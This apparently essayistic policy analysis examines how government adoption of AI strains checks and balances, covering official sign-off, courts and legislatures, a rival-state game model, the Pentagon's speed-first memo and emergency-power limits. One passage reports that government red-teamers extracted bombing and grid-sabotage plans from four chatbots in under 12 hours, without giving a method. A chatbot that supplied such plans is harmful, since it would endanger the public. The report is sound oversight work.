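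A recent scandal may also make officials more careful. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found that ordinary citizens followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. They didn't find this among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The scandal might explain the difference, but so might the civil servants' training.

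Sign-off can be a stronger check if officials record their own decision before they see the AI's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces overreliance on AI, although people like such systems less. The extra step also takes time, so an agency that adopted AI to save work has a reason to drop the step. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that people who receive direct answers rely on them more over time and then miss even obvious errors. Spatola therefore wants agencies to test whether officials can still spot failures after long use, which an agency could do by occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation.

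Even a careful official can judge only the material they are shown. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws a parallel between the palace eunuchs of China's Tang dynasty and software that ranks files and drafts decisions. Emperors had the eunuchs carry urgent military orders, and over time the eunuchs came to choose which reports the emperor saw first. Niu also found that countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after accounting for how much AI they used. Niu suspects that such governments absorb failures before the public hears of them, but they may simply have fewer.

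Sign-off therefore works best for catching ordinary mistakes, and only if agencies design it carefully. It is a poor defence against a leader, who can choose the official, the system and the files the official sees. Reviewers outside the executive are better placed to check a leader, if they can keep up.

### The gap between the branches

The US government's list of AI uses covers only executive agencies, so it doesn't show how far Congress and the courts have adopted AI. But the executive branch has far more people, with nearly three million employees. Congress has 535 voting members and their staff, and a federal trial judge usually works with a few law clerks. The Lawfare article by legal scholars also lists mass firings of inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, among recent strains on the system of checks.

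Colombia's courts have taken up AI quickly but without much coordination. The council that administers them surveyed 3,152 judicial employees, and about a third had used AI, most often ChatGPT, according to Manrique and colleagues. The Constitutional Court also has its own system, PretorIA, which helps it process human rights cases.

Manrique and colleagues' tests suggest that a general chatbot is least reliable on the law a court would need to check a government. The 15 models averaged 71 percent accuracy on administrative law, which governs what agencies may do, compared with 81 percent on labour law. They scored the same on procedural law as on administrative law, and higher in the other eight areas. In free-form answers, only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The models had no internet access, so a system that could look up statutes should do much better,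 and companies have released stronger models since. But the staff who opened ChatGPT may not know when it has looked something up.

Total staff numbers exaggerate the gap in one way, because they include many executive employees who treat patients, guard borders or forecast the weather. A court doesn't need to match those employees. A better measure is the number of decisions each reviewer has to cover, which depends on how much AI speeds up each side.

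Even if the executive and the bodies that check it buy the same software, the executive will probably gain more speed. Suppose AI cuts the time for reading and drafting to a tenth. If reading and drafting make up 80 percent of an agency's work on a decision, the agency finishes in 28 percent of the old time, or about 3.6 times as fast. If they make up only 40 percent of a court's work, because the rest is hearings, argument and deliberation, the court finishes in 64 percent of the old time, or about 1.6 times as fast.

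Lawfare's scholars give more reasons to expect the executive to pull ahead. Besides having more tasks to hand over to AI, the executive has a single head, while members of Congress must agree with each other before they can defend their shared interests, and often put party first. A government can also control data centres and software centrally much more easily than it can control a large workforce.

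### Equipping courts and legislatures first

Lawfare's scholars therefore raise the idea of "differential acceleration", developing AI for the courts and Congress faster than it would otherwise arrive so that they keep pace with the executive. The scholars think the courts may need it most. Their other ideas include tools that help members of both parties quickly negotiate and draft a law against an abuse, executive branch systems that automatically update congressional committees, and AI that audits the executive's AI without revealing secrets.

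Bolton and Thrower found that presidents sidestepped a hostile Congress more when it had little capacity, which gives the general idea some historical support. Their evidence concerns people and organisation, not software, but AI tools would be another way to add the same kind of capacity.

Better tools could also make courts less dependent on what agencies tell them. Judges have often deferred to agencies partly because agencies know more about a subject. The US Supreme Court weakened this practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), and Lawfare's scholars ask how much reason to defer would remain if AI gave courts comparable expertise. But that expertise has to be independent, because a court's model that shares the agency's blind spots is likely to miss the same errors.

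Checkers also don't have to review as many decisions as the executive makes. Suppose an agency's system makes 10 million decisions a year and 1 percent of them are unlawful. An auditor who examines 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unlawful decision, and the same sample size would be enough if the agency made 100 million. A court could then stop the practice with a single ruling. When errors are widespread, a small office can check a very large ministry if it has access to the records and the skill to read them.

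Random samples are bad at detecting targeted abuse. If the system wrongly refuses only one person in 10,000, all of them critics of the government, a sample of 300 people has about a 3 percent chance of including one. An auditor would need to search every record for a pattern, which AI makes much more practical, or rely on complaints from the people affected. Both approaches require records that the executive holds, and a leader who is abusing power will try to keep them secret. Auditors gain little from faster software if they have no legal right to see those records.

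If courts speed up, judges may also start to approve AI-written summaries and drafts the way officials approve recommendations. Using AI to find a missing document or a misquoted statute is safer because a clerk can confirm the result in minutes. If AI wrote the ruling first and the judge then reviewed it, the courts would take on the same sign-off problems they are supposed to correct.

It is partly too late to equip the checking branches with ordinary chatbots before the executive, since American agencies already have them. Equipping those branches first could still work for AI agents that take over whole tasks from officials, because Lawfare's scholars judge that the most advanced AI has not yet transformed how the executive works. Congress could, for example, refuse to fund such an agent until congressional auditors have tools to read its records.

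The checks' independence also depends on who pays for their tools and who chooses them. A president can veto a spending bill that gives courts or auditors more money. In a parliamentary system, the government normally controls the majority that sets these budgets, so it can decide how well to equip the bodies that check it. Even a generous government might offer the courts free use of the ministries' system, which would save money but expose the courts to the same errors. A smaller fund that courts and auditors control themselves would better protect their independence, if they also choose different models from the ministries' and test them on their own cases.

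## What friction costs and who gains from it

Giving courts and auditors good tools takes money and time, as do most checks on a government. People who want less friction argue that a government's delay helps others or makes problems worse. A rival state may put a new weapon into service, a company may release a dangerous product before regulators have rules for it, or a banking crisis may grow while politicians bargain.

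These complaints often lump together obstacles with very different effects. A security test on a chatbot and a legislature's vote on an emergency both take time, but only the vote does much to stop a leader from gathering power.

### The Pentagon's race

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the US Defense Department, made the argument about rival states official policy in a January 9 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Alignment* here means how well an AI system does what people intend.

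Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying models. He also started seven "pace-setting projects", including one to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each has one accountable leader, reports progress monthly and had six months to produce a first demonstration.

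Most of the other orders remove obstacles inside the department. Hegseth called limits on data sharing, security approvals, testing, contracting and hiring "blockers", and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. An office that refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary, who can escalate it. As with DOGE's regulation tool, refusing takes more work than agreeing. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

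Under this strategy, the board can't waive laws passed by Congress, so formally Hegseth loosened only the friction that the executive had imposed on itself. But the department's own rules on testing and security also give officials who have doubts grounds to object, and the board can now waive those rules at its next meeting. Hegseth asked for measures of speed, use and mission impact, but not for a count of mistakes.

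The memo tells the US military to build on its lead, so the argument for speed apparently applies to the state that is ahead as well as the one behind. If both sides always have a reason to hurry, the race has no natural end.

### When loosening checks pays

A simple game shows why two rival states might both loosen checks that they would rather keep. Each state either keeps its checks or loosens them, and the table gives the value of each outcome to one state. The other state faces the same choices and values.

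| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival loosens its checks |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps its checks | 3 | 1 |
| State loosens its checks | 4 | 2 |

Loosening its checks gives a state 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps its own checks, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival loosens too. Each state therefore does better by loosening, whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they could each have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

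If haste causes errors, such as an untested system firing on its own side, the gain from loosening checks while the rival keeps them might fall from 4 to 2.5. A state whose rival keeps its checks would then do better to keep its own and gain 3. If the rival loosens, the state would still do better to loosen too. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where both states keep their checks and one where both loosen them, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

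If the rival keeps its checks with probability *p*, the state's expected payoff is 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from keeping its own checks and 2.5*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p* from loosening them. Keeping them is better when *p* is more than two thirds. A government that exaggerates its rival's haste underestimates *p*, and if both governments do this, they can start the race that each says it is only responding to.

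So far, errors have hurt a state only when it loosens its checks alone. It seems more realistic that a faulty weapon is faulty whatever the other side does. Suppose errors take 1.5 from any state that loosens. Loosening then gives 2.5 against a rival that keeps its checks and 0.5 against one that loosens too, while keeping checks gives 3 and 1. The state should then keep its checks even if its rival drops them. In this game, the better choice changes from loosening to keeping checks once the loss from errors passes 1, so much of the argument about rival states depends on how much errors hurt a state that loosens its checks.

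But leaders, not states, make these choices, and a leader may value freedom from checks for its own sake. Suppose that freedom is worth an extra 1 to the leader, and that errors reduce the gain from loosening only when the rival keeps its checks. For the leader, loosening is worth 3.5 against a careful rival and 3 against a hasty one, so the leader loosens either way, even though the country would still do better if both sides kept their checks. Competition with a rival also gives the leader a respectable reason to loosen checks, which the opposition often accepts because foreign threats tend to unite parties.

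### How fast governments adopt AI

The Pentagon's experience since January is a partial test of whether checks are what slows a democracy down. Its main chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said other companies' models would soon follow. By July it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) out of the roughly three million people it is meant to serve, which is fast adoption for any large organisation.

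Adding suppliers took much longer. News of the plan to include ChatGPT came out on February 9. In June, the launch was planned for early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived on August 31, nearly seven months after the February report (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the launch to "months of security testing". The 30-day target is for new models, so adding a supplier is not a strict test of it. Still, the department had given itself the power to waive its own rules, and apparently it either decided that this testing was worth the time or couldn't waive it.

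One of the January orders also worked against another. Hegseth wanted new models quickly, but his demand for "any lawful use" terms led to the dispute with Anthropic, which derailed the plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department then had to move its classified systems to other companies' models. By September about 90 percent had moved, Under Secretary Emil Michael said in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael thought relying on a single model had been a mistake anyway, and said users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, but he was defending the department's decision. The dispute still took up time that the 30-day target was supposed to save.

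The number of users is also a poor measure of how much the tools help. One official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and the official may have had the most favourable tasks in mind. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, connect it to other software or use it inside an email inbox. These obstacles are all limits on software, and none involves a vote in Congress or a court ruling.

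Good evidence on China is harder to find. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, imagines China's government deciding on Monday to put a new model into its surveillance systems and running it nationwide by Friday, while a democracy spends months or years on privacy law, procurement and legislative oversight. Enow offers this as an illustration and gives no figures. Within weeks of a major release by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, local governments in China announced that they were using its models. But neither an announcement nor a count of accounts shows that officials use a system. A fair comparison would measure the time from a model's release to its regular use in real decisions, and neither government seems to publish that.

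Enow's stronger point concerns errors after deployment. False alarms from China's COVID-tracking apps kept people in lockdown, and the errors persisted without courts or a free press to challenge them. This is the harm from haste in the game. Democracies make such errors too and can take years to correct them, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed, but the Dutch victims could turn to journalists, members of parliament and judges. Enow also suggests that self-censorship and the fear of state seizure hold Chinese developers back, though American limits on chip exports may hold them back as much.

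Enow is probably right that governments don't have to choose between speed and democracy when they adopt AI. A government can approve software faster, buy it through simpler contracts and fix its old computer systems without changing the role of the courts or the legislature. The rival-state argument is harder to dismiss for decisions where an enemy may act within minutes, such as the response to a cyberattack. Even there, democracies mostly let the executive act at once and answer for it afterwards, so the need to respond quickly can't justify removing that later accountability.

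### Companies that outpace regulators

Governments also fall behind the companies they are supposed to regulate. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026), who writes the AI Accountability Project newsletter, compares the budget of the US government's AI testing centre, about $10 million a year, with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. The centre's tests are voluntary and secret. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. When government investigators posing as attackers tested four leading chatbots, they needed less than 12 hours each time to obtain usable plans for bombing a target and for sabotaging the power grid.

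Veto players can produce this kind of lag without anyone changing their mind. Suppose three parties must agree on any AI safety law. They would accept 10, 20 and 30 serious AI incidents a year, because stricter rules would also slow useful products. There is no law, and there are 15 incidents a year. The party that would accept 30 vetoes any limit because incidents are already below the level it would accept. Then the models improve, and incidents double every six months. All three parties want a law only once incidents pass 30, after six months. If writing the law then takes a year, incidents reach 120 a year before it takes effect.

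In this example, the law stayed the same while the world it applied to changed, so the vetoes kept in place a policy that none of the parties would have voted for. The companies gained from every month of inaction. Faster drafting would help here, since a law written in a month would take effect when there were about 34 incidents a year. But if the most tolerant party would accept 60 incidents a year, the parties would agree six months later, and faster drafting would not make them agree sooner.

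Friction explains only part of the American lag. Kornbluh writes that the administration reversed its predecessor's executive order on AI and its progress on testing, and quotes President Trump's statement in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Trump changed tariffs on Chinese goods several times within days, so his administration's failure to move as fast on AI safety is mostly a choice. Procedures are also partly responsible, since Kornbluh blames "sclerotic process" and industry capture at the expert agencies that Congress used to rely on.

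Members of Congress have begun to propose remedies. A proposal by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require the biggest AI companies to maintain a reliable way to shut down their strongest systems, and Senator Mark Kelly's framework would give agencies six months to publish safety standards. Kornbluh also wants default rules that take effect automatically when an agency misses its deadline, as Congress once did for hazardous waste. In the example, if the default limit were 10 incidents, the tolerant party would need the others' agreement to relax it, and the companies would gain nothing by waiting.

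A fast regulator is also a risk because it is part of the executive. The Supreme Court now lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, so a regulator's power to halt a company's model within days would in practice belong to the president. A president could use it against a dangerous model or against a company that had refused to help with surveillance. Such a power is therefore safest where the law specifies exactly what triggers it and a court can quickly reverse its misuse.

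### Problems that grow while politicians bargain

Delay can also do harm when there is no rival. On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Parliament had yet to pass a cybersecurity bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Passing it sooner would have done little for the department, because the bill doesn't cover government services. Burnham's government was only promising to review whether it should.

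The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 gives better evidence, because it hit several countries with different institutions at nearly the same time. In *Institutions and Investors*, MacIntyre (2001) compared four of them. He argued that investors fear both a government that can't change a bad policy and one that can change any policy overnight. Risk should therefore be high with very many or very few veto players, and lowest in between.

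| Country | Veto players | How policy moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | At least 6 | The government announced reforms and failed to carry them out | The currency lost 25 percent and the government fell |
| Philippines | 3 | Slow but consistent | The smallest fall in investment, and a steady credit rating |
| Malaysia | 1 (the ruling party's leaders) | Sharp reversals | The economy shrank by 6.2 percent in 1998 |
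| Indonesia | 1 (President Suharto) | Strong action, then increasingly erratic | The economy shrank by 13 percent in 1998 |

In Thailand in 1997, too much friction protected the owners of weak finance companies at public expense. In March the finance minister ordered the ten weakest companies to raise more capital within 60 days. Several senior members of the government had interests in some of these companies, and they blocked the plan from inside a coalition that any member party could bring down. The central bank lent the companies money instead. By late July, after the government had suspended 16 companies without closing them, their emergency loans came to about 10 percent of the country's annual output.

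Malaysia's political system let its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, respond quickly to the financial crisis, reverse policy and remove a rival. In August 1997 he banned traders from betting against the shares of the hundred largest companies, then lifted the ban in early September. In December his finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, cut the budget by 18 percent. Mahathir reversed that policy the following summer, suspended the free exchange of the currency, dismissed Anwar and soon had him arrested.

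The Philippines was an intermediate case. President Fidel Ramos could order a 25 percent cut in departments' non-salary spending on his own authority, but he needed Congress to pass an income tax reform, which took until December 1997. In November 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a law that had freed oil prices, and Congress passed a replacement early in 1998. These reforms came late, but investors could see that they would last.

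MacIntyre rightly cautioned that with so few cases "nothing can be strongly demonstrated here". Many other explanations could fit a U-shaped curve based on four countries. The Philippines had less short-term foreign debt, partly because it had resumed international borrowing only in 1993. But in late 1996 it had the weakest credit rating of the four, so it is hard to attribute its better result to a better starting position.

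Faster drafting would have helped Thailand very little, because the same coalition partners could have blocked any rescue plan. In Malaysia it could have made things worse, since a leader who can write a new economic policy every week has more chances to reverse the last one. The study is about investors, not democracy, and it considers the number of veto players but not what each of them wants to protect. Even so, it is a reasonable warning against assuming that more vetoes are always better.

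### Whether checks make borrowing cheaper

Limits on a government can also give it an advantage over its rivals. MacIntyre's argument about volatile policy draws on the economic historian Douglass North. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by North and the political scientist Barry Weingast, studies England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Before the revolution, kings could borrow money and then refuse to repay it on the agreed terms. Afterwards Parliament could stop them, so lenders had reason to believe the Crown's promises. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, mostly to pay for war against France.

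Kenneth Schultz and Weingast applied this to international rivalry in *The Democratic Advantage* (2003). They argued that a state whose institutions make it repay can borrow more at lower rates, and so can outlast a rival that must raise the money by other means. Their cases were Britain against France in the eighteenth century and the United States against the Soviet Union. A government with debts of $2 trillion that pays 4 percent instead of 6 saves $40 billion a year, which it can spend on weapons. In the two-state game, cheaper borrowing raises the payoff from keeping checks whatever the rival does. If it raises that payoff by more than 1, the state should keep its checks even if haste causes no errors.

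Critics have found that limits on a government's power can be slow to lower its borrowing costs, and don't always do so. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after 1688. David Stasavage argued that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs, whose supporters included many government creditors, controlled Parliament. Sebastian Saiegh found no borrowing advantage for democracies among developing countries.

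Stasavage's objection is the most damaging to a simple theory, but it fits what happened in Poland, where the president's veto restrained the government only when he disagreed with it. A legislature reassures lenders if the people who hold its vetoes want the debt paid. The borrowing advantage is therefore real in some long rivalries, but it takes decades to build up, so it is of little help to a government that fears its rival will have much better AI next year.

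### Whether rivals could agree to keep their checks

Both states in the game prefer that both keep their checks (3 each) than that both loosen them (2 each), so they could promise each other to keep them. The promise isn't enough by itself, because a state that loosens while the other keeps its checks gets 4. It can hold if the states expect to deal with each other for a long time and each will loosen permanently once it catches the other cheating. The cheater then gains 1 a month until the rival notices and loses 1 a month afterwards.

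Whether a state gains by cheating depends on how soon its rival finds out. If each state cares 90 percent as much about any month as about the month before, a state does better to keep its promise when it expects the rival to notice within six months, and better to cheat when it can hide the cheating for seven. Satellite images could be used to count missile silos during the Cold War, but they can't show whether a ministry has stopped testing its software. AI also makes undetected cheating more valuable, because a state can do more with a six-month lead than it used to.

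Britain has proposed the most ambitious agreement of this kind. In September 2026 Burnham offered the country as an honest broker for a global deal on AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On November 30 he called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

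- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

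Independent checks are the most useful part of the proposal, because they could reduce how long one side can hide cheating. But they apply to developers, and none of the four guardrails limits how a government uses AI on its own citizens. The announcement doesn't mention armies. Burnham's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI, but it doesn't specify which humans, so a system that obeyed only the president would satisfy it. The Compact could still indirectly help preserve friction by weakening the claim that a country must drop its institutional checks because its rivals have none.

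Agreement will be difficult because the G20 works by consensus among 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. If each of the 21 members independently had a 90 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 11 percent. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on a report in Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The "coalition of the willing" in its headline would be easier to assemble. But a coalition without the United States and China would leave out the two states whose rivalry drives most of the argument for speed, and it would give neither more reason to trust the other.

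Britain is also putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That makes sense if a British law alone would only send developers elsewhere, but less so for rules on how British ministries and police use AI, since ministries and police can't move abroad. If governments mainly hurt themselves by acting in haste, Britain would gain from such rules whatever the G20 decides.

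## Which frictions to keep, cut or add

A government that wants rules for its own use of AI has to decide how many people must agree to each kind of decision. Requiring more agreement protects people who would otherwise be outvoted, but it slows good decisions as well as bad ones.

### The best voting threshold

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock modelled this choice in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagined someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which side of future votes they will be on. The more people the rule requires to agree, the less harm that person expects from decisions others make against their wishes, but the more time and effort it takes to reach agreement. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort.

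Let *s* be the share of people who must agree. Suppose the harm to outvoted people is 100(1 − *s*) and the effort of reaching agreement is *a* × *s*², where *a* measures how hard agreement is. As *s* rises, harm falls at a rate of 100 and effort grows at a rate of 2*as*. The sum of harm and effort is lowest when these rates are equal, so the best *s* is 50/*a*.

| Situation | *a* | Best share | Total cost |
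|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50% | 75 |
| AI makes agreement a quarter cheaper | 75 | 67% | 67 |
| Rivals' speed makes delay a quarter more costly | 125 | 40% | 80 |
| Both | 94 | 53% | 73 |

The numbers are invented, but the directions of the effects hold more generally. If AI reduces the time and effort needed to reach agreement, a country should use some of that reduction to gain more protection by requiring more agreement than before. If AI halved the time and effort, the best rule in this example would be unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock similarly argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always want unanimous consent if reaching it took almost no time or effort. Stronger competition with rivals favors requiring less agreement, and when both changes are the same size, their effects nearly cancel out.

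The best share also depends on what people are voting on. If the harm were 160(1 − *s*) instead, the best share at the starting point would be 80 percent. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected people to choose stricter rules for decisions that could take away their rights or property, and they found nothing special about a simple majority.

Near unanimity, agreement gets harder much faster than the model's *s*² implies, because each person can demand most of the gain in return for a vote. AI can draft a compromise for such a person but can't make them accept it. The model also assumes that people don't know which side of future decisions they will be on, and Buchanan and Tullock concede that it fits badly where one group expects to remain dominant. A party that expects to govern for twenty years, for example, will want a low voting threshold.

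Most importantly, the model leaves out leaders who can act without a vote and then rely on a high threshold to protect the result. The threshold should therefore be high for giving the executive a power and low for taking it back. In South Korea, for example, a bare majority of the legislature can end martial law.

### Heavy procedure in the wrong places

Alexander Mechanick, a lawyer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy* (2026) that the United States has put many of its obstacles where they do little good. He describes two changes since the 1960s. One is the "hostile turn", in which Congress passed laws that make agencies carry out studies or hearings beyond what the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires. The best known is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), under which agencies must study the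 environmental effects of major projects before going ahead.

Meanwhile, the courts created what he calls "ad hoc exceptions". Presidential orders have been outside the APA since 1992, and a 1993 Supreme Court decision made it much harder to challenge how officials distribute grants and other discretionary funds.

His examples show how uneven the result is. The Federal Trade Commission spent more than five years on a "click-to-cancel" rule, with three oral hearings that included cross-examination of witnesses. A court then struck the rule down because the agency had not met an early analysis requirement. By contrast, the Trump administration withdrew money from two large New York transport projects in what Mechanick calls political retribution. Two administrations also disregarded a law that banned the video app TikTok unless its owner sold it. In a follow-up article, *The Hostile Turn in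 Administrative Procedure, and the Ad Hoc Exceptions*, he explains that it is unclear whether anyone could successfully sue over this, partly because the law leaves the decision to the president.

The spending gap probably matters most for AI, because an agency can cancel a grant without writing a regulation. The Regulatory Review's *Federal Spending Will Be the Next Big Separation-of-Powers Fight* (2026) cites a count of more than 160 lawsuits over the Trump administration's spending decisions. Only three had reached the Supreme Court, all on its emergency docket, where it rules quickly and usually without a full hearing. According to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), people seeking unlawfully withheld money must often sue in a specialised court that may take years to award it, and they then can't ask an ordinary court for immediate relief. An agency could therefore use AI to pick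 out a thousand grants, cancel them in a week, and defend the cancellations in court for years.

Mechanick wants Congress to repeal the extra studies, require a careful comparison of costs and benefits for a few especially important decisions, and let courts review presidential orders and spending. He opposes the simpler option of keeping all the procedures but barring courts from enforcing them, because that would weaken the useful procedures too.

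He thinks the APA already provides most of the useful friction. When the Trump administration tried to stop a wind farm that was 80 percent complete, a judge blocked the order a month later as arbitrary. Courts rejected five more attempts to halt offshore wind projects within six weeks. Environmental lawyers also seem to value the law. Earthjustice's *The Law That Can Stop Trump’s Environmental Agenda* calls it the group's "not-so-secret secret weapon".

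But the APA's own requirements are also burdensome. In an example from *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), changing one number in a rule on fine particles in the air took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Much of that work came from the ordinary comment process, which Mechanick would keep, so repealing the added statutes would leave a good deal of delay in place.

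The law professor Nicholas Bagley had earlier attacked the American attachment to procedure in *The Procedure Fetish*, arguing that procedure does less than lawyers think to make agencies legitimate or to protect them from powerful interests. In a version of the essay for the Niskanen Center, he cites a study of 40 rules in which businesses sent nine times as many comments as public interest groups. He also points out that the Federal Reserve had a 69 percent favourability rating even though it sets interest rates without a comment process.

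Bagley's evidence on business influence is persuasive, but his evidence on legitimacy is less relevant to the danger of a leader gathering power. He notes that the public trusts the armed forces even though they face few procedural limits. But a leader attempting a coup would need the armed forces more than any other institution, so public trust in them doesn't show that they are safe. Bagley would still keep the duty to give reasons for major actions, civil service protection and some court review. He also warns that a government unable to get things done might increase the appeal of a strongman who ignores limits.

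### What the added studies can stop

Mechanick knew of only one case in Trump's second term in which the added statutes had restrained an alleged abuse of power. It involved a warehouse the government wanted to turn into an immigrant detention centre. Later events make NEPA's record look somewhat better.

The federal government had spent more than $1 billion on warehouses in 11 cities for immigrant detention and planned to hold up to 10,000 people at a single site (Hollingsworth, Foley and Santana, *Federal officials plan to offload some warehouses purchased for immigrant detention*, 2026). In April 2026 a federal judge blocked the conversion of a Maryland warehouse while the state's lawsuit continued, finding that the government had "failed to clear the low bar" of basic compliance (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Bars Md. Immigration Detention Center Retrofit Over NEPA Violations*, 2026). By May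 the Department of Homeland Security was doing the environmental reviews it had first skipped in Maryland and New Jersey (Bloomberg Government, *ICE Changes Environmental Review Plan for Detention Centers*, 2026). In June it dropped the New Jersey conversion, and officials reportedly planned to give up seven of the 11 warehouses.

NEPA deserves only part of the credit. Hollingsworth and colleagues also describe objections from both parties, a new secretary who paused purchases, and an internal audit of the prices. A delay can help objectors by keeping things as they are while opposition grows, as the Maryland order did for the building. But NEPA only requires a study, so the department could have finished the study and gone ahead. NEPA's protection can also be brief. In August 2025 a judge used the law to halt the expansion of a Florida detention centre known as "Alligator Alcatraz", as JURIST's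 *US district court halts expansion of ‘Alligator Alcatraz’ immigrant detention center* (2025) reported, but an appeals court overturned the ruling within two weeks.

Other defenders of NEPA care more about pollution than about abuse of power. In *The Price of Speed*, Xuereb (2026) argues that weaker reviews shift the costs of building onto people nearby without reducing the total. Before NEPA, the federal government let an oil company drill off Santa Barbara, California, with 239 feet of protective casing instead of the required 300. The well blew out in 1969 and spilled more than three million gallons of oil. The spill is good evidence for enforcing safety rules but weaker evidence for NEPA, because the government had waived an existing rule that might have prevented it.

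Researchers also disagree about how much NEPA slows construction. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* found that 28 percent of its sample of large projects, all with completed federal environmental studies, faced lawsuits before construction. Adelman (2024), in *Permitting Reform's False Choice*, concluded that the shift to clean energy doesn't require weaker environmental procedures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* (2025) accepts Adelman's data but argues that it supports reform. Counting lawsuits can't settle the disagreement because it leaves out projects that developers never proposed because they expected to be sued.

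In *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, Liscow (2025) proposes a reasonable compromise in which fewer lawsuits after a decision are exchanged for more planning and public participation before it. AI strengthens the case for this compromise, since a study that software wrote in a day is little evidence of how carefully officials thought. An early hearing still lets residents object before anyone signs a contract.

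### Emergency powers that lapse

In August 2026 Representatives Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced a bill that would end any national emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved the emergency, according to *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a press release from Cohen's office. Approval would take a simple majority in each chamber, senators couldn't filibuster the vote, and any member could force one, according to Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers*. At present, 34 senators loyal to the president are enough to keep an emergency in force.

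El Salvador shows how a loyal legislature can defeat such a limit. Its constitution restricts the suspension of certain rights to 30 days, but a new decree can extend it for the same period (Legislative Assembly of El Salvador, *Decreto N° 333*, 2022). The Assembly declared a state of exception against gangs in March 2022 and has kept renewing it. In August 2026, 57 of its 60 members approved the 54th extension (Dinero, 2026). The Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group, says in *Four Years of Ongoing Human Rights Violations in El Salvador* (2026) that the government has detained more than 91,000 people, many without warrants or sufficient evidence. Supporters credit the policy with a sharp fall in murders.

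Even raising the threshold to 90 percent would not have stopped that extension. Renewal can also become routine. The ruling party's leader in the Assembly customarily asks members to waive the normal procedure, according to El Salvador Now's *State of Exception Extended Through January 2026* (2025).

Presidents could also evade the American bill by letting one emergency lapse and declaring a similar one the next day, with a new justification that AI wrote in minutes. Congress could prevent this by barring repeat declarations based on the same facts. It should also vote on each emergency separately, so that leaders can't combine forty of them into one vote. The lapse could also let a few legislators whose votes are essential demand unrelated favours in return for continuing a response to a real disaster. The first 30 days give the government some time to act, but an epidemic can last much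 longer.

### Delays that match the damage

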